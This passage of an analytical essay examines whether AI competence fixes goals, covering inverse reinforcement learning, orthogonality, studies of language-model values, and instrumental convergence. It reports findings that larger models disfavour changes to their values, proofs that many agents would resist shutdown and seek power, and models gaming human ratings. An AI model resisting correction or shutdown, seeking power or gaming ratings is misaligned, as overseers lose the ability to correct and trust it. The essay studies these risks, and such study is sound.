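| Wheat | 10 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Rice | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Barley | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

Both plant wheat, and both would choose barley if they had no wheat seed. They will make the same choice from any set of crops. Tom's probability for a dry year is half of Mira's, but everything that happens in a dry year matters twice as much to him. His probability for a wet year is one and a half times hers, and everything that happens then matters two-thirds as much. The changes cancel out:

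probability × value = (probability × k) × (value / k)

Here k can be a different positive number for each kind of year, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1.

Offering the farmers bets would not help an observer either. Mira is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in a dry year and one that pays $1 in a wet year, because she thinks both are equally likely to pay. Tom thinks the dry-year ticket is only a third as likely to pay, but if money matters to him in the same way as crops do, a dollar is worth three times as much to him in a dry year, so he is indifferent too. To infer his probabilities from his bets, an observer would have to assume that a dollar is worth the same to him every year, which is an assumption about his values.

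Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* describes a more general version of this trade, which goes back to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker and applies to agents that also assign probabilities to their own actions. Demski draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal part is its probability and whose vertical part is its probability multiplied by its value. Within limits, rotating all the arrows together changes both the probabilities and the values but leaves every preference unchanged. Some readers doubted that this shows anything deep about belief. One replied that probabilities can come first, from rules about how beliefs should fit together, and values can be added afterwards.

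We can tell Mira and Tom apart by asking for forecasts and checking them. Suppose both honestly report their probabilities for 100 years, and 50 of those years turn out to be dry. Mira's log loss is 1 bit a year. Tom's is 2 bits in each dry year and about 0.415 bits in each wet one, averaging about 1.21. Over the century he loses about 21 bits more than Mira, so the actual record is about 1.8 million times as likely under her probabilities as under his. No comparable record can show that a crop in a dry year is really worth 10 and not 20.

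If Tom learns from the record and moves his probability of a wet year to 0.5, his choices can change. Suppose a better variety of rice is worth 12 to Mira in a wet year, and so 8 to Tom. Before he sees the record, they both prefer it to wheat, with an expected value of 6 against 5. Afterwards Mira still prefers the rice, but Tom prefers the wheat, because the rice is now worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to him and the wheat 0.5 × 20 = 10. Now that their beliefs agree, their different values lead them to different choices. In the same way, two AI systems could behave alike at first and then differ more as they become better forecasters, even if neither system's values change.

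Forecasts can be scored only on questions that get an answer. If Mira and Tom disagreed about something that no observation could settle, an observer would have no forecasts to check, and could attribute the same choices to either different beliefs or different values.

### How much behaviour reveals about goals

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training case, rewards for behaviour can't favour one over the other. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, have worked out how many goals fit a given pattern of behaviour. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent can take. The best behaviour is the one that earns the most reward.

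In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell determined exactly which reward functions make a given policy the best one. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the agent's state. Let V list the total reward that the agent can expect from each state onwards if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Let P* list the probabilities of each next state if the agent does what its policy prescribes, and let Pₐ list them if it takes some other action a. The policy is best if, for every a:

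(P* − Pₐ)V ≥ 0

In other words, no other action leads to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because V is then zero and every policy is equally good. Many other reward functions usually meet it too. Ng and Russell suggest choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This narrows the candidates, but it is an extra assumption that cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

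Some of these differences are harmless. Doubling a reward function, for example, doesn't change the preferences it represents. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences remain with unlimited data and which of them matter.

Some agents make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more reward. Their behaviour reveals more about their reward function than a perfect agent's does, because their error rate shows how strongly they prefer one action to another. Even so, two kinds of change to the reward function would leave their behaviour the same. The harmless kind adds reward for entering a state and subtracts reward for leaving it. For example, a robot might value a reward 0.9 times as much for each step of delay. It could then get 9 extra points for entering a hall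 and lose 10 for leaving it on the next step. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 9 and cancels the gain. This kind of change never affects which policy is best, in any building.

The other kind of change matters more. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens half the time, and gets 10 points if the door opens and none if it stays shut. A push earns 5 points on average, and would still earn 5 if the scores were swapped. The robot's choices depend only on the average, so an observer can't tell from them whether its goal is an open door or a shut one.

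If someone then oils the hinges so that the door opens 90% of the time, a push earns 9 points on average under the original reward function but only 1 under the reversed one. The gap can be as large as one likes. With −126.25 points for an open door and 136.25 for a shut one, the average is still 5 on the sticky door but −100 on the oiled one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the chances of what happens next change for some action, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could give that action any average reward in the new environment.

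The result assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after the action. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, such as being at the door and pushing, this kind of change is impossible. The assumption is plausible because people often care about how an action turns out.

Better data can remove much of the ambiguity. If an observer can ask the agent to choose between gambles over entire histories, its answers determine its reward function except for harmless changes and the rewards for steps that it could never reach. Behaviour in several environments helps too, since the robot that wants the door shut may stop pushing once the hinges are oiled. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent gives some weight to keeping its choices random, one can recover its reward function, up to a constant, from its behaviour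 in sufficiently different environments or at two different levels of patience. So how much freedom training leaves depends partly on how varied the training is.

### Agents that may not be good at getting what they want

All these methods assume something about how the agent's behaviour relates to its preferences. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most of them use one of three standard assumptions: that the agent acts perfectly, that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, or that it balances reward against randomness. People don't fit any of these exactly.

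Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the agent's preferences into actions and includes all its biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation can't work out both, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

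A chess player who usually wins may want to win and be good at chess, or may want to lose and be so bad at losing that every attempt produces a strong move. Both descriptions imply exactly the same games. The player may also have no preferences and make these moves by reflex, or may care only about making precisely these moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a player's behaviour doesn't settle what the player wants. The player who wants to lose is about as simple to describe as the one who wants to win, because the only change is a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The reflex player is nearly as simple as any explanation can be, since its description contains little beyond the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it has to specify which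 biases the player has and how strong they are. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help here, though it did with the sticky door. People still guess one another's wishes fairly well, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

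If a system wins when its examiner asks it to win and loses when asked to lose, it would be perverse to say that it always wants the opposite and always fails. A test of competence can therefore rule out that explanation for assigned tasks. But the system may have succeeded because it wants to do what it is told, wants a high score, or expects to gain something later by appearing useful.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, even when the agent's actions follow from a world model. To predict more, a developer needs other evidence, such as how the system was trained or what happens inside it.

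### Do values change as agents learn?

Yudkowsky's argument separates an agent's beliefs, which training makes more accurate, from its goal, which could be anything. Jessica Taylor rejects this division. She thinks that values change as intelligence grows but do not converge.

One of her reasons is that real agents have limited computing power. Nobody can calculate the expected utility of every possible action in a complex world, so less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay $1 to swap their drink for one they prefer. Starting with tea, they pay for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and end up with the same drink and $3 less. A more intelligent agent is likely to notice the pattern and change its preferences. Combining high intelligence with badly inconsistent values is therefore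 awkward, which counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

This argument is convincing, but consistency limits only how preferences fit together. The person could escape the loop by ranking tea, coffee or juice first. An agent that wants only paperclips can be as consistent as one that wants to cure diseases. So a competent agent is likely to have consistent goals, but we can't infer from its competence which goals those are.

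Taylor's next reason is that agents describe their goals with concepts, and learning can change those concepts. Suppose a conservationist wants to save every species of gull and thinks of a species as a group of birds that can breed with one another. The conservationist then finds a chain of populations in which each can breed with its neighbours, but the two at the ends can't breed with each other. The original goal doesn't determine whether the populations count as one species or two.

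A commenter in *Which values are stable under ontology*, an online discussion of this problem, replies that people simply restate their values in the new terms, just as they kept caring about other people after learning that people are made of atoms. This reply works when the old concept has an obvious counterpart in the new picture. But the conservationist has at least two reasonable options, and knowing more about gulls doesn't decide between them. Two equally well-informed conservationists could choose differently, so learning has changed their goals without making them agree.

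The third reason is that people's values change when they reflect. Someone who cares about suffering nearby may conclude that distance is irrelevant and start caring about suffering far away. Defenders of the standard division can say that this person always cared about suffering in general and has only learned what that implies. Taylor doubts that one can separate every such change into a fixed value and new beliefs about it, particularly in human brains, where language and argument help form the values people act on.

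*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a formal model of values changing in this way. Standard decision theory treats an agent as uncertain about facts but not about what it values. London and Mohseni extend it to agents that refine their values, and prove a counterpart to the theorem that free information has value for a rational agent. They also find that when several agents refine their values, a situation where one can gain only at another's expense typically becomes one where all can gain. For example, two cooks who both want the last orange may work out that one cares about the juice and the other about the peel. They can then share the orange and both benefit, even though they still want different things.

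Taylor does show that beliefs and goals divide less neatly than Yudkowsky suggests. Some beliefs, such as those about statements that no proof can settle, never have to converge, and some features of goals, such as their consistency, do improve with competence. Convergence depends on whether some prediction or task would expose a difference. Counting the apples on a tree will expose a disagreement about how many there are, but usually not one about whether to want them.

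### Would a very intelligent mind discover what is good?

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Some realists argue that this gives intelligent minds a reason to converge on the same goals. They reason that a mind that can learn mathematics can discover truths it can't see or touch, so it should be able to discover moral truths as well. If it is rational, it will then act on them.

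Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays appears to support this view. His preference seems irrational even though he makes no mistake about how pain feels or what a Tuesday is. If becoming more rational would change his preference, it might also change the goal of an AI that wants only paperclips.

The comparison with mathematics is the weakest step. A trainer can check many mathematical answers against proofs, and a mathematical error can lead to a contradiction or a failed prediction, but a false moral view may lead to neither. Some moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist, accept this. They think reasoning mainly makes a person's views more coherent, so a thinker who starts from bad enough views could end up with coherent but false ones. Others answer that reasoning also gives people new insight into what matters, as when someone realizes that the day of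 the week can't make pain less bad. If so, more intelligent minds may have more of this insight, though nobody has shown that they must.

Even an AI that discovered the moral truth might not follow it. It could know that lying is wrong in the same way it knows that lying in court is illegal, and use both facts to plan a lie. Moral realists can say that such a system isn't fully rational. They may be right, but a system can be just as competent and dangerous without being rational in this sense.

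In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that a highly intelligent agent could have a given goal must believe that no efficient program could pursue it, that a society that devoted a million years and vast resources to building such a program would fail, and that every possible method of training would fail too. Anyone who claims this about nearly all goals must also believe that builders who knew about the problem and did everything they could to keep their AI's goal from changing would still fail. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how strong a chess program would have to become before it started to feed the hungry.

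A committed moral realist can accept all these consequences, so Armstrong's list doesn't refute the view. But Armstrong also describes a way to build the agents in question. People threatened with death will work skilfully at almost anything, from filling in forms to solving equations. Similarly, a designer could combine a capable system that cares above all about staying in operation with a simple program that shuts it down unless the number of paperclips keeps rising. The combined system would pursue paperclips with all the skill of its capable part. The realist would have to explain why no such combination could stay highly intelligent, or why the capable part would eventually choose to do good and accept being shut down.

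This makes it very unlikely that competence determines moral goals in all possible minds. Reflection might still make most intelligent agents somewhat better. Testing that would require comparing many systems and making sure the more capable ones had not also received more moral training.

### Goals whose content an agent has to discover

Another argument for convergence doesn't need moral realism. The goals people give AI systems often refer to things the system must investigate, such as health or prosperity. Suppose a government tells an AI to maximize a country's long-term economic output. The AI considers forced labour, studies the evidence and finds that forced workers invent less, work badly and revolt. It rejects the idea, although nobody told it that forced labour was wrong. Any system with the same goal that understood the subject equally well would do the same.

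Systems that share a goal do converge in this way, but only in their beliefs about how to achieve it. A good recommendation also depends on the facts. If forced labour did increase output, the same investigation would lead the AI to recommend it. When a goal is worded vaguely, the AI may be able to find out what the government meant, but it will act on that only if its goal is to do what the government meant.

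The argument does suggest that competence is more useful in a system that wants to help a particular person. Such a system doesn't need a complete list of the person's wishes in advance, because it can learn them, and the more it knows, the more effectively it will help. One of the DeepMind researchers made a similar point against Yudkowsky, that helping a given agent might be a fairly simple core for good aims.

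The difficulty is getting training to produce that goal instead of a close substitute. A system that wants to help its users and one that wants high ratings from them will behave alike whenever the users judge correctly. *AGI Ruin* points out that people make predictable errors when they rate an AI's answers, so the best predictor of their ratings will predict those errors too. For example, if users tend to give high marks to confident answers, a system that wants to help may score lower because it tells them when it is unsure. In such cases, training can reward the wrong goal instead of merely leaving the goal undetermined.

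## Whether larger language models come to share values

Even if training could produce almost any goal, it might push most models towards the same ones. The best-known evidence that it does is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between possible states of the world. The larger models chose more consistently than the smaller ones, and their preferences were more like one another's.

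### From choices to utilities

The study used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Models were shown pairs of outcomes and had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which they would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues repeated each question, usually ten times, and presented the options in both orders. The order matters because a model with no clear preference may always pick the same letter. GPT-4o tended to pick A in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging over both orders turns these same-letter answers into an even split, which the researchers treat as indifference.

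There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked only about some of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close. They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their version, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

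Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, both with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose the horse about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices. If the model has no stable ranking, no means and variances will match its choices well. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

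Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

These utilities predicted open-ended answers as well as choices between "A" and "B". When asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

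### Are the utilities becoming more alike?

Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. The higher two models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the more similar their utilities tended to be, even when they came from different developers. The researchers call this *utility convergence*. They suspect it comes from pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, because developers use much of the same text.

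Some of the trend could also come from weaker models answering more randomly. If half of the variation in two small models' measured utilities were noise, their utilities would correlate at only 0.5 even if their underlying values were identical. For two large models with identical values and a tenth of the variation from noise, the correlation would be 0.9. One could check for this by comparing the agreement between two models with the consistency of each model's answers when the questions are reworded. The study reworded its questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and their rankings stayed much the same, even in seven languages, but the check matters most for the weakest models.

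Models also come to agree on some questions just by understanding them. Nearly everyone would prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike, and a model trained on human writing will probably make the same choice once it understands the question. Models' preferences can therefore be very similar across all 500 outcomes and still differ meaningfully on the questions people argue about.

Other preferences are hard to attribute to good judgement. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Skill at prediction or planning does not seem to require a model to value lives at that rate.

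### How models rank changes to their own values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would accept having their values changed. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. For example, a model that now prefers a horse to a kayak would instead prefer the kayak. The researchers had the models compare these futures with ordinary outcomes to estimate a utility for each reversal.

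The severity of a preference reversal is the current difference in utility between the two outcomes. The study's corrigibility score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model assigns to it. A low score means that the model assigns lower utility to reversals of stronger preferences. Scores fell as models grew larger, so larger models were more opposed to major changes in their values.

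This finding concerns stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues write that it does not show present-day models actively resisting such changes, and active resistance is what corrigibility is supposed to rule out. Noise may also explain part of the trend, because random answers push any correlation towards zero. A small model could therefore share a large model's dislike of severe reversals without showing it as clearly.

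A bigger difficulty is that severe reversals of a model's preferences tend to be changes for the worse. A model that strongly prefers falling poverty to an asteroid strike has good reason to dislike a future in which it prefers the asteroid strike, and so do its developers. The model might still accept retraining that its developers chose. A better test would use reversals that the developers want and the model does not.

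### Consistency when an outcome improves

If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should normally still prefer A when A is made better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from the earlier study. They wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a ladder of seven. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from a very deep one to a very mild one. They checked the ladders for ambiguity and kept 100.

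They then compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. One ladder and one fixed statement give a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve is consistent if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. These are the shares of consistent curves for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

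| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard model picked the better of two versions from the same ladder at least 99% of the time in both modes. Many of its inconsistent curves therefore contain a cycle. For example, it prefers a mild recession to a deep one and the deep one to some fixed statement, but prefers that statement to the mild recession.

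Coherence did not consistently increase with size in the GPT-5.4 family. The standard model, the largest, scored lower than Mini both with and without reasoning, and its score without reasoning was also lower than Nano's with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the standard model's best result. Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The highest score of any model was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

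Ajayi and colleagues warn that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called *distillation*. They conjecture that distillation makes the smaller models more coherent.

Their measure also has weaknesses. It is strict, because a single dip in six steps makes a curve inconsistent. If each step independently had a 91% chance of going the right way, the result would be the standard model's 58.6%. But a completely flat curve passes, so a model that rejected all seven versions every time would count as perfectly consistent. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of them showed a statistically clear rise, compared with 86.1% for Nano without reasoning, even though far fewer of Nano's curves were consistent. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of clear rises in all three GPT-5.4 models,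 so some of the improvement in the table may come from flatter curves.

Tests for cycles among separate outcomes still report almost perfect coherence. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 teaching scenarios in 102,960 questions and found that 99.78% of the sampled triples contained no cycle. Small inconsistencies rarely produce a cycle in such a test because three scenarios picked at random usually differ a lot. They are much easier to find among the versions on a ladder, which are close together.

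Both sets of results can therefore be right. Very weak models don't rank even very different outcomes consistently, while more capable models do. Greater capability seems to make this broad consistency more likely. But among models that already have it, larger ones are not reliably more consistent in finer comparisons.

### Competence or shared data?

Consistent models could still have different values, so consistency alone doesn't explain why their values are similar. Competence might force models towards the same values, or their values might be similar because developers use overlapping text and similar *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

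If competence fixes a model's values, changing its training data should either leave those values unchanged or make the model less capable. If the values come from the data, they should change with it while capability stays about the same. Under the first explanation, the values of model families from different developers should also converge as the models grow, whereas under the second, differences between families could persist or widen.

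Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of the first kind in *Value Drifts*. They took Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained copies of each on one of two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and responses. Neither is meant to teach values.

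Bhatia and colleagues asked the resulting models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models had adopted the most common stance in their training data, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The researchers found no loss of performance on four standard tests of general ability.

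In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. The share of Democratic answers in the training data rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Of the models' answers that matched either party, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. The models' opinions were generally more one-sided than their training data, and they also shifted, though less, on questions left out of the training. General performance on eight benchmarks did not vary systematically with the mix of answers.

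These experiments produced equally competent systems with different values. This shows that competence leaves values free to vary, though only for political opinions in fairly small models. A developer might find it harder to change the values of a much larger model, but nothing in these results suggests that doing so would require making the model less capable.

Liu and colleagues also found that models can become alike without being trained on one another's opinions. They had models with strong leanings answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and trained smaller models on 5,000 of these answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions in every combination tested, including when the teacher and student came from different model families. Developers who train on answers from other developers' models, such as the OpenAI model's answers in WildChat,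 may therefore copy values along with skills.

### Differences that grow with size

Comparing model families can test whether values converge at larger sizes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between answers.

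Christian and colleagues trained reward models from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using the same choices and settings. They then had the reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The typical contrast was between "freedom" and "love". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any post-training.

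In all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), the Llama model leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma model towards "love". The gap generally widened as the models grew, but it should have narrowed if greater capability made these values converge.

The widening gap is less conclusive than it looks, because the measure gives more weight to words the models are likely to produce. The gap would grow if larger models put more probability on their most likely word, even if they ranked the words in the same order. The result also comes from a single question. Still, the gap did not close over a large range of model sizes.

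When trained on about 100,000 or more of the same human choices, the Llama and Gemma reward models largely stopped differing on these words, although reward models made from Alibaba's Qwen remained distinct from both. So common post-training data can make models more alike, as the shared-data explanation predicts.

The evidence favours shared data as the main source of similar values, but it does not rule out a weaker effect of competence that makes some values more common without making them unavoidable. All these experiments started with models already trained on large amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same. Detecting an effect of competence would require training models on data that don't overlap and post-training them separately. Explaining why capable networks represent things alike requires the same kind of experiment, though without the separate post-training.

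### Do capable models fail in a consistent direction?

If capable models were converging on a goal their developers did not intend, their failures should become more consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random.

Suppose a faulty scale weighs a 10-kilogram sack, showing 11 half the time and 15 the other half. The average reading is 13, so the systematic part of the error, called the *bias*, is 3. The readings vary around their average by 2 either way, which gives a variance of 4. The average squared error splits exactly into these parts:

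error = bias² + variance = 9 + 4 = 13

The random share is 4/13, or 31%. Hägele and colleagues applied the same idea to language models released in 2025, usually by collecting at least 30 answers to each question. They found that the random share rose with the length of a model's reasoning, on both science questions and programming tasks. This was not only because harder questions take more reasoning. When a model answered the same question many times, its longer attempts had a larger random share than its shorter ones, even though they were about equally accurate.

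Among Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

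Random error can make up a larger share of the total even when there is less of it. A better scale with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 would have a random share of 67%, yet its variance would be half that of the first scale. Random errors are also easier to remove, since averaging four independent readings cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more like industrial accidents than like agents steadily pursuing the wrong goal. But their main experiments used tasks with a known right answer, for which they believe the training objectives were about right. They worry that when an objective is wrong, the bias it causes will dominate as other errors disappear.

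## Dispositions that serve almost any goal

Agents with different goals can need the same things. An agent that collects stamps and one that studies glaciers will both do better with money, good maps and a working body. Competence does not constrain their final goals, but it can favour certain dispositions, because a capable agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

### Five useful aims

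In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom turned a similar idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

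- staying in existence, since an agent that is still around can keep working towards its goal
- keeping its present final goals, since an agent that comes to want something else will stop pursuing them
- becoming more intelligent and better informed
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Most of these dispositions have exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. A software agent that can copy itself may care little whether a particular copy survives. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

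Even an agent with a modest goal may keep gathering resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them again, and then gather resources to check the count more thoroughly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if gathering resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

### Counting outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim by counting the options each choice leaves open.

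Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw each outcome's value independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on leaves N outcomes open, it is best in N cases out of N + 1, which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for 99.

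The result does not depend on the distribution. Say the four values are 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements like these to prove that, in many environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the versions of any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that share to at least three-quarters for a small example. It adds that in Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" screen and survival leaves thousands of situations open, perhaps only one goal in a million would make immediate death the best choice.

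The shutdown results require a patient agent, one that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the two states that immediately follow its choice, and if those states have random values, each is better half the time.

The count also leaves out how much an agent gains by staying on. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting shutdown has a cost on the same scale, perhaps because people fight back. A short calculation gives the share of agents for which resistance is still worthwhile:

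| Cost of resisting | 3 outcomes open | 99 outcomes open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |

If resisting shutdown carries a penalty of 0.5, the share of agents that resist can never exceed half, however many outcomes staying on leaves open. An agent that values shutdown at more than 0.5 would need an outcome worth more than 1 to make up for the penalty, and no outcome is worth that much. So agents in this model do tend to avoid shutdown, but people can weaken that tendency a good deal by increasing the penalty for resisting.

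### Is there always a more powerful option?

Researchers often group Bostrom's aims as forms of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. Some positions make an agent more likely to succeed at anything it tries, for example by giving it extra money or computing power. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose such a position and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

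Survival serves almost any goal, because an agent that survives can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. This assumes that its death changes nothing else. If developers would replace a switched-off medical AI system with a better one, being switched off has a different effect from doing nothing, and may better serve the system's goal of curing a disease.

According to Tarsney, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some aims are convergent but does not count the pursuit of power among them. Gallow also points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and the thesis that power is a convergent aim becomes true but uninteresting. Tarsney's definition avoids this problem because it does not refer to the agent's own ends, but it has a different weakness, which is that real choices almost always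 involve giving something up.

For example, say an agent faces four outcomes and can have one of two powers. A veto removes one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. Here is how likely two agents are to get an outcome they like:

| | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
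| Agent that likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one agents with random goals are more likely to choose. To predict whether agents would choose the veto or the boost, we would need to know something about their goals.

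The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which is better than almost any alternative for almost any goal. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI system with a good chance of taking control of everything. It is less useful when many agents of similar strength hold one another in check, because seeking power is then risky and may mean giving up other things the agent wants.

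Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not give way.

### From most goals to trained goals

These theorems concern ideal agents whose goals are, in effect, random. They support the claim that, for most possible goals, a highly competent agent would have a reason to avoid being shut down. But developers do not choose AI systems' goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random. If training reliably produced systems that wanted to accept shutdown, it would not matter how rare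 such goals are among all possible ones.

The counting argument applies again wherever training leaves a goal open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, a warehouse robot's training might settle how it values everything that happens among the shelves but never involve shutdown or anything outside the building. If its values for shutdown and three outside outcomes are still effectively random, it will again favor avoiding shutdown in three cases out of four. If the trainers had included shutdown and rewarded the robot for accepting it, those values would not be random. The argument therefore weakens as training leaves fewer values open, and designers have also tried to close the gap about shutdown directly.

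The argument also assumes that training produces an agent that pursues a goal as the theorems describe. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimize reward, and treats this as a general caution against applying theorems about optimal agents to such systems.

### Agents with many values

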